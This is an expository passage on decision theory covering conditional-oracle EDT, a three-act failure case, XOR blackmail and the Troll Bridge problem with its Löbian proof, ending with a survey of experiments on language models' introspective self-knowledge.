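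Conditional-oracle EDT avoids that problem. The agent consults an imaginary device, called an oracle, that identifies which of two acts is more likely to succeed given that the agent does it. The oracle's answers must be accurate about a world that contains both the agent and the oracle. They must also be the limit of cases in which every possible set of answers has some probability, so that the agent sometimes takes each bill. In all of those cases, the agent correctly values taking the $10 above taking the $5, so in the limit it takes the $10 with certainty. Game theorists similarly test an equilibrium by supposing that players occasionally "tremble" and choose an act by mistake.

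This repair can fail when there are three acts. Suppose one part of the agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and handing control to a second part, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The agent can get stuck with the first part always handing over control and the second always choosing 1/2. This happens if, in the nearby cases, choosing 1 is correlated with a higher chance that the first part chose 0. The agent then misses the best payoff to avoid a payoff of 0, even though the chance of getting 0 is zero in the limit.

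The repair also removes an EDT agent's only defence against XOR blackmail, which was being absolutely certain that she would refuse. In the nearby cases, she sometimes pays, and her house is sound whenever she does. So paying looks better to her in the limit as well.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, an agent goes wrong by reasoning about its own source code. It can stay put for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 if the bridge holds. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the system of arithmetic it reasons with is inconsistent, meaning it can prove a contradiction. The payoff is then −10. We assume that the system is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to a payoff of 10 or 0. It can then reason as follows.

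1. Suppose I cross. I must have proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
2. Suppose I can also prove that crossing leads to −10. Then my system proves two different payoffs for the same crossing, so it is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does lead to −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.

By Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is the statement that crossing leads to −10. The agent proves S, so it doesn't cross, and it gets 0 instead of 10.

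Like an EDT agent, this agent judges crossing by what would follow from it, so it treats crossing as a sign that its arithmetic is inconsistent. A causalist would answer that walking over a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. A CDT agent that was confident that arithmetic is consistent, and held that fixed, would cross and get 10.

Commenters disagreed about whether the agent's reasoning is a mistake. One restated it in plain English and said it seemed sane. In this version, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own system is consistent. But a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the agent had better not cross. The argument is valid, but the agent still misses a payoff it could have had.

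More self-knowledge wouldn't help, because the proof already relies on the agent knowing all of its source code. CDT seems to do better here without any gap in access. The original commenter allowed an exception for problems with an unusual causal graph, and this is one of them, since the agent's act is connected with a fact of logic that nobody would normally count as one of its causes or effects.

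### Can machines know themselves well enough?

In July 2017, Demski wrote that robots with hidden preferences were badly designed but not unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time. In October, after proving that EDT and CDT agree for agents who know their own strategies, Demski asked whether advanced AIs might still face some fundamental barrier to introspection, and thought not, citing a series of mathematical results about systems that can reason about their own beliefs and outputs. The two remarks are compatible, because those results concern what a system could know about itself, and people may still build systems that know much less.

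Experiments on language models give some support to both remarks. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. On simple tasks, a model predicted itself better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, but the method failed on more complex tasks. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but both experiments suggest that models have real but patchy introspective access. Neither shows precision close to the roughly 0.001 that Demski's argument needs with Newcomb's prizes.
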